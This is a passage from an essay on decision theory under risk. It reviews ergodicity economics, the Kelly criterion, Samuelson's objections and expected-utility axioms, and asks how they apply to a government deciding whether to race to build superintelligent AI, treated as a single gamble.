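Collins shows how much this matters with a model of evolution. Each animal can have one offspring for certain or gamble on a coin toss that gives an average of 1.5 or 0.6, the same payoffs as Peters's coin. If every animal gets its own toss, the gamblers' population grows by about 5% a generation and soon exceeds that of the cautious type, which stays constant. If a whole family line shares each toss, nearly every line of gamblers shrinks, and over a long enough time they all die out, leaving only the cautious type.

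A catastrophe caused by superintelligence would strike everyone together, so humanity resembles the animals that share a toss. A government could not defend the gamble by saying that most civilizations that took it would do well, because no pool of civilizations exists to compensate the ones that did badly. That removes one argument for maximizing expected value, but it doesn't determine how much risk to accept. And in Collins's model, the gamblers who share a toss die out only after many generations of tossing.

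### Whether a single decision needs parallel worlds

Peters accuses economists of assuming that a person can experience the ensemble average. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in the supplement to *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that he has misunderstood expected utility. A person can calculate the expected utility of a decision she will make only once, even if she never receives the average. A person who tosses Peters's coin once will not end up with $105, but she can still use that figure to compare the toss with another offer. The famous justifications of expected utility, by Ramsey, von Neumann and Morgenstern, and Savage, do not rely on parallel universes or on averages over people or time.

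Peters and Adamou answer that a calculation over imagined worlds, only one of which will occur, is not automatically connected to what happens to the person making it. They write that "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility." As evidence, they point to the risk-neutral player, who accepts every toss of the coin because each one raises his expected wealth. As the game goes on, he is almost certain to lose nearly everything.

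That answer works only for a long series. In a single toss, the same player is as likely to gain $50 as to lose $40, and losses cannot compound. Expected utility theory can also evaluate the whole series. A person with log utility would refuse 100 tosses, while a risk-neutral person would accept them despite knowing she had an 86% chance of losing money, because the rare wins are so large. Many people would think her unwise, but her calculation does account for the repeated tosses. Doctor and colleagues' method applies to a bet that happens only once, while Peters and Gell-Mann say theirs was not made for such a bet.

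### The three-round counterexample

Doctor and colleagues also argue that growth can be the wrong goal even when wealth multiplies. They imagine a person with $10,000 who must choose between two processes, each lasting three rounds.

| | Process A | Process B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each round | wealth × 0.001, for certain | wealth × 10 with probability 99.99%; wealth × 10^−200,000 with probability 0.01% |
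| Result after three rounds | $0.00001 | $10 million with probability 99.97%; otherwise almost nothing |
| Expected change in log₁₀ wealth per round | −3 | −19.0001 |

Process A multiplies the $10,000 by 10^−9, which leaves a thousandth of a cent. Process B has a 99.97% chance (0.9999³) of three good rounds, but its expected change in log wealth per round is 0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 200,000, or about −19. Anyone who ranks the processes by growth rate must therefore choose A, which is certain to wipe out the money, even though B would almost certainly turn it into $10 million.

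A defender of Peters can reply that three rounds are not the long run. The disaster in process B is so rare that it has an even chance of having happened only after about 6,900 rounds, and until then the person who chose B is probably ahead. Peters and Adamou claim only that the growth-optimal choice will win after a "sufficiently large" time. But anyone who makes this reply concedes that the theory gives no guidance over three rounds, and therefore none over one. A longer series would not remove the problem altogether, because Doctor and colleagues can construct a similar example for any finite number of rounds by making the disaster rarer and more severe.

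The example counts equally against log utility, which ranks the processes in the same order. Under log utility, a thousandth of a cent is far better than an even smaller sum, although neither would buy anything. Applied to a race, log utility would make small differences between one crushing defeat and another matter more than large differences in the chance of winning.

### Preferences, spending and short lives

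Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, describe ergodicity economics as traditional growth maximization with "a new metaphysical justification". They argue that no general theory of choice under uncertainty can leave out psychology, because people facing the same gamble may reasonably want different things. In a published reply, Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023) say that Ford and Kay have misread the theory as applying only where no measurable uncertainty remains. They concede that if this reading were correct, the criticism would be right and the theory would be a trivial version of expected utility, but they maintain that uncertainty is large in the situations they study. Ford later wrote on an online forum that the reply did not address the substantive points.

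Peters's coin helps to explain the disagreement. After 1,000 tosses, a player has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of being ahead, so almost anyone who prefers more money to less would refuse to play. After 100 tosses, the chance is 14% and the average gain is very large, so whether to play depends on how much the player values that chance. After one toss, the odds are even. Hulme and colleagues may be right that their model works under considerable uncertainty, but the choice depends more on preferences when more uncertainty remains, and in a single race all of it remains.

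Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, compares the theory with expected utility in a standard investment problem. An investor divides her money between a safe asset with return *r* and a risky one with expected return μ and volatility σ. The growth-maximizing share in the risky asset is (μ − r)/σ². The share that maximizes expected utility is (μ − r)/(γσ²), where γ measures her risk aversion. The two are equal only when γ = 1. If the risky asset has an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, and the safe asset returns 2%, the growth maximizer borrows to invest 150% of her wealth in the risky asset, while someone with γ = 3 invests 50%.

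Toda then changes the problem so that the investor lives for three periods, earns an income and decides in each period how much to spend and how much to invest. Economists can solve this once they know her utility function, but Toda doubts that ergodicity economists can. Doctor and colleagues raise a related objection, that people care about what they consume throughout their lives, not only about their final wealth.

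Peters and Adamou's 2026 paper answers part of this complaint by going beyond additive and multiplicative repetition, as Peters had promised. It explains how wealth changes but doesn't address how much of it to spend before the game ends. A government in an AI race likewise has to weigh the welfare of people alive now against later power, and a growth rate doesn't determine how to make that tradeoff.

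### The gambling experiments

Toda's main criticism is that ergodicity economics has produced few testable predictions. One is that people will be risk-neutral (γ = 0) when gains and losses add, and will act as if they had log utility (γ = 1) when gains and losses multiply. Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021) tested this prediction on 18 people in Copenhagen in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*. On each of two days, participants received about $155 and learned how a set of abstract images changed their money. The images added or subtracted fixed sums on one day and multiplied the participants' money on the other. Participants then made 312 choices a day between pairs of gambles without seeing the outcomes, and the experimenters applied ten of those outcomes at the end. The most likely values of γ were 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the multiplicative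 day.

Doctor and colleagues dispute what the change means. They say it was a mistake to analyse every choice as if it paid out separately, because participants received only a final sum, which the experimenters had capped. They also think the effects of multiplication are harder to judge, and people tend to be more cautious when unsure of the odds. Participants could therefore have been more cautious on the multiplicative day even if nobody was trying to maximize growth.

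*Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment designed to meet some of these criticisms. The researchers published their plan in advance, showed participants their wealth throughout and updated it after every choice. The estimates of γ were 0.10 for the additive game and 1.06 for the multiplicative one, and all 58 participants were more cautious in the multiplicative game. People who were more cautious in one game also tended to be more cautious in the other, so individual taste still mattered.

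Collins calls this "a strong result" but notes that participants still had to remember what the images did, which leaves some doubt about the odds. The participants also seem to have treated the money in the game as all they had. A person who wants her total wealth to grow should count her savings too, and the stakes in either game may be small compared with those savings.

The experiments are good evidence that people change their attitude to risk depending on how a bet repeats, but they do not test what people do when a bet will not repeat. Skjold and colleagues explain that a one-shot lottery does not specify how the bet would repeat, so an experimenter cannot tell whether their theory predicts γ = 0, γ = 1 or something else.

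## The classic objections to maximizing expected log wealth

The economist Paul Samuelson argued for nearly forty years that the long-run case for Kelly's rule rests on a mistake. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979, reprinted 2011), he accepted the mathematical result that a Kelly bettor will "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk" with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of plays grows, but he denied that this gave him any reason to bet differently. One of his objections bears directly on a single AI race, because it implies that many people should stake the same fraction of their wealth whether they bet once or a hundred times.

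### Almost certainly richer, but no better off

In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing* (1971, reprinted 2011), Samuelson agreed that after a long series of bets Kelly's rule makes it "virtually certain" that a gambler ends up richer than with another strategy. Her expected utility can still be lower, because it depends on how much she gains or loses as well as how often she comes out ahead.

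Suppose a woman with relative risk aversion of γ = 2 bets repeatedly on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Her best stake is about 10% of her wealth, half the Kelly stake of 20%. The table shows the chance that a Kelly bettor finishes ahead of her. It also shows, for each stake, the guaranteed sum she would value as much as playing the series with a starting wealth of $100.

| Flips | Chance that the Kelly bettor is ahead | Worth to her of a 10% stake | Worth to her of the Kelly stake |
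| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | $101 | $100 |
| 10 | 63% | $111 | $100 |
| 100 | 70% | $276 | $100 |
| 1,000 | 94% | about $2.6 million | $100 |

For her, betting the Kelly stake is exactly as good as not playing, however long the series. With γ = 2, she wants to minimize the average of 1/wealth, and a flip at the Kelly stake leaves it unchanged, because 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1. After 1,000 flips the median Kelly bettor has about $56 billion, yet she would accept her original $100 instead of making those bets. Few real people would, but she does because a tiny chance of ending with almost nothing dominates the average.

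### Different tastes, different stakes

Samuelson's next objection is that Kelly's rule maximizes expected utility only for people with log utility. For an even-money bet with a probability *p* of winning and *q* of losing, someone with risk aversion γ who stakes a fraction *f* of her wealth has an expected utility proportional to

[p(1 + f)^(1−γ) + q(1 − f)^(1−γ)] / (1 − γ).

This is highest where p(1 + f)^(−γ) = q(1 − f)^(−γ), which rearranges to

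(1 + f)/(1 − f) = (p/q)^(1/γ).

For the 60% coin, p/q is 1.5, so the equation gives stakes of 38% for γ = 0.5 (where the right-hand side is 1.5² = 2.25), 20% for γ = 1 and 10% for γ = 2. As γ approaches zero, the right-hand side grows without limit, which is why a risk-neutral gambler stakes 100%.

Defenders of the rule do not dispute this. Ziemba says there is "no controversy here", and notes that Thorp himself, with Whitley, showed in 1972 that different risk-averse utility functions lead to different optimal decisions. Samuelson's *The Backward Art of Investing Money*, an essay for Institutional Investor, calls it "a stupid desideratum" to seek the greatest probability of winning the biggest lottery.

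The equation also supports part of the case against all-out racing. For every γ above zero, the right-hand side is finite, so the best stake is below 100%. A gambler with even slight risk aversion of this kind should therefore hold something back, even on a single flip. The advice never to stake everything can thus apply without repeated bets, as long as she can choose any stake and keeps whatever she doesn't bet. If she must choose between staking everything and nothing, then with γ = 0.5 and a 60% chance of winning, she should stake everything if winning would multiply her wealth by more than about 2.8.

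### Why the number of bets drops out

Suppose she stakes the same fraction *f* on each of *n* independent, identical bets, and each bet multiplies her wealth by a random factor *X* that depends on *f*. If she starts with W₀ and ends with W_n, then

E[u(W_n)] = W₀^(1−γ)/(1−γ) × E[X₁^(1−γ) × X₂^(1−γ) × … × X_n^(1−γ)]

= W₀^(1−γ)/(1−γ) × (E[X^(1−γ)])^n.

The first line expresses final wealth as a product, and the second follows because the bets are independent. Raising a positive number to the power *n* does not change which *f* makes it largest or smallest, so the best *f* is the same for one round as for a hundred. The same is true under log utility, where the product becomes a sum of *n* equal terms. She can't do better by changing the fraction between bets, because the best fraction for the last bet does not depend on her wealth at that point, and the same argument applies to each earlier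 bet in turn.

Samuelson illustrated the point in letters to Ziemba with three investors called Tom (γ = 0.5), Dick (γ = 1) and Harriet (γ = 2). Each can hold cash or a stock that is equally likely to quadruple or to lose three quarters of its value. If they must choose one, Tom takes the stock, Harriet takes cash and Dick is indifferent. If they can mix the two, Tom still puts everything into the stock, Dick puts in half and Harriet puts in two ninths. Their choices stay the same however many periods remain before retirement.

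Samuelson then supposed that Dick persuades Harriet to copy him. If she starts with $100, one period of her own mixture is worth $111 to her and one period of Dick's is worth $100, so copying him loses her about 10% of the value she could have had. Samuelson asked whether this harm would fade if she repeated the mistake many times, and answered that "No such Limit Theorem is valid." The harm compounds, so that after ten periods her own mixture would have been worth $287 to her, while Dick's is still worth $100.

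For a party with this kind of utility, the fact that an AI race happens only once is no reason to stake more or less. Anyone who uses Kelly's rule to oppose all-out racing needs a reason other than repetition, and a critic who dismisses the rule because there is only one race has not shown that a larger stake would be right. Both have to argue about the party's risk aversion, the odds, and what it would keep after losing.

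Alexander imagines a history in which people run ten gambles like AI at even odds. Repetition makes the danger more vivid, but it doesn't change whether a gambler with γ = 0.5 should accept. Suppose she faces an even chance of ruin and can only accept or refuse. If success would multiply her wealth by five, she should accept one such gamble, and she should also accept ten in a row, despite a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of ruin. If success would only triple her wealth, she should refuse one gamble and refuse ten. A gambler whom no prize could persuade to accept the ten has a γ of at least 1, and she should refuse the single gamble too.

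### When the horizon does matter

The proof assumes that risk aversion stays constant as wealth changes, that the bets are independent and identical, and that the gambler has no other resources. In *Samuelson Interview* (2018), a conversation with the economist Robert Merton, Samuelson recalled taking up the question because everybody assumed "without argument" that investors should become more conservative as they age. He thought the assumption could be right for other reasons, and he gave several in his Institutional Investor essay.

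One objection is that people may tolerate more risk as they grow richer. Suppose a family should hold half its money in shares when it has $500,000 and three quarters when it has $5 million. If it expects to become rich, it should move towards three quarters now. Another objection is that a young professional can work harder to make up a loss. Similarly, a state that could rebuild its AI industry after a defeat has some reason to be bolder than one that could not.

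Samuelson's remaining exception is for returns that tend to reverse, so that bad years make good ones more likely. Investors more cautious than a Kelly investor should then hold more shares, and bolder ones should hold fewer. In each of his exceptions the horizon matters because of something specific that happens later, and anyone making such an argument about an AI race would have to identify what that is.

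### Utility with a ceiling and a floor

Power utility has no ceiling when γ is below 1 and no floor when γ is above 1. Samuelson's 1971 paper also covers people whose utility has both a ceiling and a floor. He found that no fixed fraction is optimal for them. Their best strategy changes with wealth, and is usually riskier than Kelly's when they are poor and safer when they are rich.

For example, suppose a gambler values every dollar up to $200 equally and places no value on money beyond that. She has one flip of the 60% coin left. If she has $100, she should stake all of it, because each extra dollar staked raises her expected utility until a win would take her to $200. If she has $190, she should stake only $10, or about 5% of her money.

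The number of flips now matters. With many flips left, she could bet the Kelly fraction until she reached $200, and she would almost certainly get there. Small changes to that fraction would make little difference, and Samuelson found more generally that infinitely many fixed fractions near Kelly's give the same utility in the limit. With one flip left, she would have to bet everything to have any chance of reaching $200.

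Some states may value power in roughly this way. A government that mainly wants to be secure from its rivals gains little from power beyond what security requires, and may see little difference between a bad defeat and a worse one. Such a government has reason to stake more on a single race than it would in a series if it is far from secure, but has little to gain from racing if it is already secure.

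### A second mistake about long series

The law of large numbers is one source of the belief that long horizons favour Kelly betting. Merton and Samuelson (1972) identified another, the log-normal approximation, in *Fallacy of the log-normal approximation*. When a gambler multiplies her wealth by many independent factors, the distribution of her wealth, suitably scaled, approaches a log-normal one, meaning that the logarithm of wealth follows a bell curve. Merton and Samuelson showed that choosing the strategy with the highest expected utility under the log-normal instead of the true distribution confuses two limits, and that the result need not be a useful approximation.

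For Peters's coin, a log-normal distribution with the right mean and variance of log wealth overstates average wealth. After 100 tosses, it gives an average of about $18,600 instead of $13,150, and after 1,000 tosses, its average is about 32 times too high. The log-normal describes ordinary outcomes well, but the average depends on extreme ones, where even a small error per toss compounds.

### What the defenders reply

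Ziemba wrote his response to Samuelson partly because the investment company Fidelity asked him in 2011 to explain Samuelson's objections. He says the objections are theoretically correct and sharpen the theory, but he thinks they detract little from Kelly betting in practice. Ziemba and MacLean likewise report "no disagreement" with Samuelson's analytic points.

Ziemba's simulation of 700 favourable bets supports both halves of this view. The bets range from even money with a 57% chance of winning to odds of 5 to 1 with a 19% chance, and the Kelly stakes run from 14% of current wealth down to 2.8%. Starting from $1,000, the 1,000 runs ended as follows:

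| | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median final wealth | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Mean final wealth | $48,135 | $13,069 |
| Best run | $483,883 | $111,770 |
| Worst run | $18 | $145 |
| Runs ending above $10,000 | 598 | 480 |
| Runs ending above $500 | 916 | 990 |

A typical full Kelly bettor did very well, but Ziemba cites the $18 run in agreeing with Samuelson that no series is long enough to guarantee a good result. People who agree on every number in the table can still prefer different columns, because the choice also depends on their utility functions. Someone with log utility would value the full Kelly series at about $16,900. Someone with γ = 2 would value it at exactly $1,000, the sum she started with, and the half Kelly series at about $4,060.

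Ziemba quotes a more philosophical defence from Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory. Kelly had argued that the Kelly investor eventually gets ahead of a rival with a different fixed portfolio and stays ahead. Markowitz therefore thought it "an unobjectionable use of language" to say that the Kelly investor does better in the long run. He added that this does not imply that a particular investor with a finite life should follow the Kelly strategy.

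Markowitz also pointed out that the two sides make different assumptions about utility. Samuelson assumes that a person's utility function for final wealth stays fixed as the game gets longer, in which case the Kelly strategy never becomes even approximately optimal for people without log utility. If people have a fixed utility function for their rate of growth, the Kelly strategy is optimal in the limit. For example, someone might care equally about raising growth from 1% to 2% a year over a decade or over a century, even though the century makes a far larger difference to final wealth.

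That defence doesn't extend to a single bet, because it needs a series long enough for the achieved growth rate to stabilise. After one bet, the growth rate is the logarithm of the factor by which wealth has changed. Any utility function for wealth can therefore be rewritten as one for growth, so Markowitz's assumption no longer favours any particular stake.

Ziemba and Markowitz insist more firmly that nobody should bet more than Kelly. Ziemba reports that in blackjack with a 2% edge, a full Kelly bettor has a 67% chance of doubling her money before losing half of it. The chance is 89% at half Kelly and 50% at twice Kelly, where there is no growth. Betting more than Kelly therefore lowers both growth and security. Samuelson's Tom still bets more than Kelly, putting everything into a stock with zero long-run growth, because that maximizes his expected utility. The case for this limit is persuasive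 for people who want growth and security over many bets, but it does not show that Tom is wrong.

The defenders' best evidence comes from people who bet many times. An early version of *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack, Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, which Thorp revised in 1998, puts his total bets in the securities markets over thirty years at $80 billion. Ziemba's favourite example is the Medallion hedge fund, which makes thousands of trades lasting from three to eight seconds. But *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* reports that while log betting can become nearly dominant after a moderate number of plays when risk is low, the long run can be "quite long" for risky bets such as many business ventures. An all-out AI race is more like these risky ventures than like Medallion's trades.

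Levy (2025), in *The maximum geometric mean criterion*, reviewed the debate and sided with Markowitz in practice. For portfolios of stocks and bonds, he found that the growth-optimal choice is best for every investor with a risk aversion below 1.7. More cautious investors should prefer it too once their horizon reaches 12 to 15 years, if extreme preferences are set aside as economically irrelevant. This is useful advice for pension savers, who can hold a mix of stocks and bonds for that long, but it offers little support for a party in a race, which faces a single contest that could leave the loser with nothing.

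### The unlikely histories that decide long bets

The woman with γ = 2 who would trade a median of $56 billion for $100 is an extreme case of a general pattern. In *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, Eden, Samuelson (Larry, of Yale) and Steiner (2026) work out which histories determine a person's expected utility over a long series. In their model, a person chooses a policy once, such as staking 20% on every flip, and cares about her wealth at the end.

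Kelly concentrated on the typical history, in which 60% of the flips land heads. The probability of some other share *s* shrinks exponentially as the number of flips *T* grows, at roughly e^(−I(s)T). For independent flips of a coin with a probability *p* of heads,

I(s) = s log(s/p) + (1 − s) log((1 − s)/(1 − p)).

But wealth also grows or shrinks exponentially, and under power utility so does the utility of each history. Expected utility is the sum of probability times utility over all histories. In a long enough series of bets, the kind of history whose total probability times utility has the largest exponent contributes more to this sum than all the other kinds together.

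Let r(f, s) be the growth rate from staking *f* when a share *s* of the flips land heads. The sure growth rate that is as good as the whole series then approaches

- the maximum over *s* of r(f, s) − I(s)/(1 − γ), if γ is below 1;
- the minimum over *s* of r(f, s) + I(s)/(γ − 1), if γ is above 1.

A person with low risk aversion therefore chooses as though an unusually lucky history were coming, and a person with high risk aversion as though an unlucky one were. Log utility falls exactly between them, and only there does the typical history decide. On the 60% coin, the results are:

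| Relative risk aversion | Share of heads that decides the choice | Best stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| γ = 0 (risk-neutral) | 100% | 100% |
| γ = 0.5 | 69% | 38% |
| γ = 1 (log utility) | 60% | 20% |
| γ = 2 | 55% | 10% |

Each stake is the Kelly stake for a coin that lands heads at the rate in the middle column. Eden and colleagues use this equivalence to reconcile Kelly with Paul Samuelson. In their account, people with constant risk aversion make Kelly bets, but on distorted odds. The distortion can be very large. In 1,000 flips of this coin, the chance of at least 69% heads is about one in a billion.

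The same method explains the $100 valuation. When the woman with γ = 2 considers the full Kelly stake, her valuation depends mainly on histories with about 50% heads, in which a Kelly bettor loses about 2% a flip. The chance of 500 heads or fewer in 1,000 flips is about one in 10 billion, but it cancels all the value she would otherwise see in the likely fortune.

Over a long enough horizon, a bettor with constant risk aversion would not give up any fixed part of her growth rate, however small, for a perfect forecast of the share of heads. The forecast would help her in most histories, but it would add almost nothing in the one that determines her expected utility, because she has already chosen the best stake for that history.

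Eden and colleagues also consider people who both fear ruin and hope for extraordinary wealth, with a utility such as w − 1/w. In their example, a stock gains 10% in 95% of periods and loses 80% in the other 5%, while cash loses 3% every period. A risk-neutral investor puts everything into the stock. An investor with this mixed utility puts in about 87%, the most she can hold before her fear of ruin outweighs her hope of wealth. Her caution would puzzle an observer who saw only ordinary histories, since ruin almost never happens. Unlike people with constant risk aversion, she would pay for a forecast. She could do equally well without one by splitting her money at the start into two funds, one suited to the lucky history and the other to the unlucky one.

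Eden and colleagues do not claim that people ought to choose this way. They are open to the view that applying expected utility to very long horizons stretches it "beyond plausibility", and note that nobody can check the probabilities of events that almost never occur. This weakens Samuelson's side of the debate for long series of bets, where it may be wiser to choose by the typical history than by expected utility when a one-in-a-billion chance determines which option ranks highest.

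Rare histories dominate expected values when many results multiply together, but one race has only one result, so this objection does not weaken expected utility as a guide to a single race. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, which is common enough to observe in principle and matters under ordinary utility functions. A party deciding whether to race has to weigh that risk directly, because a single race has no typical history to rely on.

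## How to judge a bet that happens only once

The usual argument for maximizing expected log wealth depends on a long series of bets, so it doesn't apply to a single race. Expected value and expected utility can seem to have the same problem, because nobody ever receives an average, and people often explain averages as what a gambler would get per bet in the long run. But if that were the only reason to use expected value or expected utility, nobody could explain why a 96% chance of winning a single race is better than a 4% chance.

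### Peirce's two packs of cards

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described the problem in 1878. A man must draw one card, either from a pack of 25 red cards and one black card or from a pack of 25 black cards and one red card. A red card will bring him eternal bliss, and a black card eternal misery. Peirce thought the man should clearly choose the mostly red pack, even though he can never repeat the draw.

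Peirce could not easily reconcile this with his own theory, in which a probability describes how often a kind of inference proves right when people make it repeatedly. In a single case, he wrote, "probability can have no meaning". A man who draws the black card from the mostly red pack gets no consolation from the 25 red cards he missed. The same problem applies to a whole lifetime of risks, because their number is finite and their combined result is uncertain too.

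Peirce concluded that a logical person must care about more than his own fate. Someone who cared equally about everyone who might face such a choice would want them all to use the mostly red pack, since about 96% of them would then draw a red card. He wrote that "logic is rooted in the social principle." The community a logical person cared about had to be unlimited, and Peirce admitted that nobody had reason to think the human race would last forever, but he thought it was enough to hope that it would.

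Peirce's answer is a strange one to give the man with the cards, because a completely selfish man has just as good a reason to prefer the mostly red pack. It also fits badly with a race that could kill everyone, because it relies on a community that such a race could end. Many decision theorists instead treat a probability as a degree of confidence, which a person can have about a single event. The man is about 96% confident of a red card from one pack and 4% confident of one from the other. With only two possible outcomes, that is enough to choose a pack, but probabilities alone don't determine whether a certain half share of something is better than an 80% chance of all of it.

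### Expected utility without a long run

The long run would be a poor foundation for expected utility anyway. *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* gives a counterexample called gambler's ruin. If a fair coin returns three times the stake on heads, a player who values every pound equally maximizes expected utility by betting all her money on every toss. After ten tosses she has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of having nothing, so maximizing expected utility does not always make a player likely to end up with the most utility.

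John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a different justification in the 1940s, based only on a person's preferences among gambles. They assumed that she can compare any two gambles, and that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Their third assumption, *continuity*, is that if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble that yields either A or C is exactly as good to her as B. Their fourth, *independence*, is that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B, as long as the other 70% is the same in both cases.

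A state might face three possible futures: dominance, a half share of the world's resources, or defeat. We can assign dominance a utility of 1 and defeat a utility of 0. By continuity, there is some chance of dominance, with defeat otherwise, that the state values exactly as much as a guaranteed half share. If that chance is 85%, the half share has a utility of 0.85.

Suppose the state can choose between a certain half share and a gamble with a 60% chance of a half share, a 30% chance of dominance and a 10% chance of defeat. By independence, replacing the half share in the gamble with its equivalent, an 85% chance of dominance and a 15% chance of defeat, makes the gamble no better or worse. The result is a 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.3 = 81% chance of dominance, and defeat otherwise. The gamble's expected utility is also 0.81. A certain half share is worth 0.85, so the state should refuse the gamble.

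This argument doesn't rely on repetition, so it is no weaker for a bet that happens only once. It supports maximizing expected money only for someone who values every dollar equally. The 85% figure is also entirely up to the state. A bolder government might say 50% and a more timid one 99%, and both could satisfy all the axioms.

The continuity axiom rules out treating any outcome as so terrible that one would reject every gamble with the slightest chance of it. Someone with log utility rejects every gamble that could lose them everything, and so violates continuity. An absolute ban on risking total loss therefore cannot be justified by von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and needs a separate defence. Philosophers have argued more about another of those axioms, independence.

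### Samuelson's colleague

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Paul Samuelson described offering his lunch companions a bet on one coin toss. They would choose the side and either win $200 or lose $100. One colleague refused because he would feel the loss of $100 more than the gain of $200. But he said he would accept a hundred such bets, since the law of large numbers would then make him virtually sure to come out ahead.

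He was right about the odds. A hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000, and he would lose money only if he won fewer than 34 of them. Stefánsson, in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, puts the chance of that at about 1 in 2,300 and quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's opinion that "no sane person would reject" the offer.

Samuelson nevertheless proved that an expected-utility maximizer could not have these preferences if he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach along the way. Stefánsson presents the proof starting from the last toss. After 99 tosses, the colleague will be somewhere between $9,900 poorer and $19,800 richer than he is now. Anywhere in that range, he would rather not make the hundredth bet, so he prefers 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning, he prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

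Samuelson thought his colleague had confused adding risks with dividing them. Taking a hundred bets of this size raises the largest possible loss from $100 to $10,000. If the colleague had instead asked for a hundred bets that each won $2 or lost $1, the largest possible loss would have stayed at $100, and any loss would have been very unlikely. Likewise, an insurer's owners become safer when more of them share the risk on the same ships, not merely when the insurer covers more ships.

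The proof depends on the colleague refusing the bet at every level of wealth in the range, and Samuelson warned in a footnote that without this condition a long series might be worth accepting. Ross (1999) showed in *Adding Risks* that accepting a series of good bets while refusing each one alone is consistent with expected utility theory and "quite usual". Suppose a man counts each dollar above his present wealth as 1 and each dollar below it as 2.5. A single bet is worth ½ × 200 − ½ × 250 = −25 to him, so he refuses it. But two bets are worth +25, and a hundred are worth almost 5,000. If he wins the first bet, losing the second still leaves him above his starting wealth, so he counts each dollar of that loss as 1 instead of 2.5.

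Other utility functions produce the opposite result. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson’s Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, studies people who become more willing to risk a fixed sum as they get richer, including everyone with log or power utility. He finds that they need more wealth to accept several of these bets than to accept one. Someone with a relative risk aversion of γ = 2 accepts one bet if he has at least $401, but needs $1,103 to accept eleven. With $420, he would accept one bet but refuse a package of two, because losing both would leave him with $220.

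So repeating a bet can make it more attractive to some expected-utility maximizers and less attractive to others. The colleague's refusal is also hard to explain with ordinary power utility. By Whelan's figures, if γ = 2, he would refuse the single bet only if his wealth, including his future earnings, were less than $400.

### Caution about risk itself

The philosopher Lara Buchak suggests that people can be cautious for a reason other than the diminishing value of money. In her theory of *risk-weighted expected utility*, a person may give extra weight to how badly a gamble could turn out. Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that the weight of each outcome depends partly on the probability of getting something strictly better.

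Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, applies the theory to Samuelson's colleague. The calculation begins with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight. For a cautious person, that weight might be the square of the probability of doing at least that well. If the colleague values every dollar equally, a single bet is worth

−100 + 0.5² × 300 = −25.

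The $300 difference between losing $100 and winning $200 gets a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.5, so he should refuse a single bet. Two bets are worth −$12.50, three about $9, and a hundred $4,005. The theory is consistent with both of his answers, refusing one bet and accepting a hundred, which is one of its attractions.

It can do so because it drops independence. Stefánsson traces the disagreement to one step in Samuelson's proof, the claim that if the colleague would reject another bet whatever the results so far, he should not include it in the package from the start. A person who looks at the whole spread of results can deny this, because gains on some tosses tend to offset losses on others. Stefánsson therefore argues that the proof begs the question against anyone who thinks risk aversion is rational.

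Thoma objects that hardly anyone makes only one bet in their life. People choose lunches, trains, jobs and investments, and each choice carries some risk. If Buchak's cautious person plans for all these choices together and sticks to the plan, the average value she places on each small gamble approaches its ordinary expected utility. She would then behave almost exactly like an expected-utility maximizer, even in the cases that were supposed to favour Buchak's theory. She can avoid this by considering each bet alone, but the theory's advice then depends on how she divides up her life.

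The argument is about small bets, and it is much weaker for a very large one. Suppose the colleague has accepted his hundred bets, and someone then offers him one more toss, which would win him $2 million or lose him $1 million. With the same weights, accepting would lower the value of his whole position by about $250,000, because the small bets barely dilute the large one. A decisive AI race would be even larger relative to anything else a state does, so a follower of Buchak could consistently be cautious about the race and relaxed about everyday risks.

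For someone like the colleague, the case for caution is strongest in a single bet. *Why bet Kelly?* explains statistically how repeating bets of a fixed size helps. After *n* bets, the expected profit has grown in proportion to *n*, but the typical deviation from it has grown only in proportion to √n. A hundred bets therefore have a hundred times the expected profit of one bet, with only ten times the spread. Repetition is thus a common reason for boldness, and someone who says that a state may race boldly because it will race only once has given up that reason.

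### The dispute over Kelly and log utility

Members of the online forum LessWrong have argued over whether the Kelly rule requires repeated bets or only a particular utility function. SimonM began *Kelly isn’t (just) about logarithmic utility* by stating three times that "Kelly is about repeated bets." He later added "(just)" to the title and said he regretted the opening.

Abram Demski, in *Kelly is just about logarithmic utility*, replied that every argument he had seen for the rule either assumes log utility somewhere or is mistaken. He began with a person who values every dollar equally and should therefore stake everything on any favourable bet, however many rounds there are. Demski concluded that people who dislike this strategy in repeated bets "must not prefer it for a single-shot bet, either."

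That inference holds for anyone with constant relative risk aversion, because their best stake does not depend on the number of bets. It fails for someone whose utility has a ceiling, because they may need to stake everything when only one bet is left.

John Wentworth, commenting on SimonM's post, defended the rule by appealing to typical outcomes. In a long series of independent, multiplying bets, wealth settles so close to its typical path that the Kelly bettor does best by the median or any other fixed percentile. Demski answered with a fair coin that triples the stake on heads. Someone who bets half her money on each of 100 flips breaks even if exactly 50 land heads. If she starts with $100, she ends with $400 after 51 heads and $25 after 49. These two results are almost equally likely and average $212.50, so the break-even result is a poor guide to the average.

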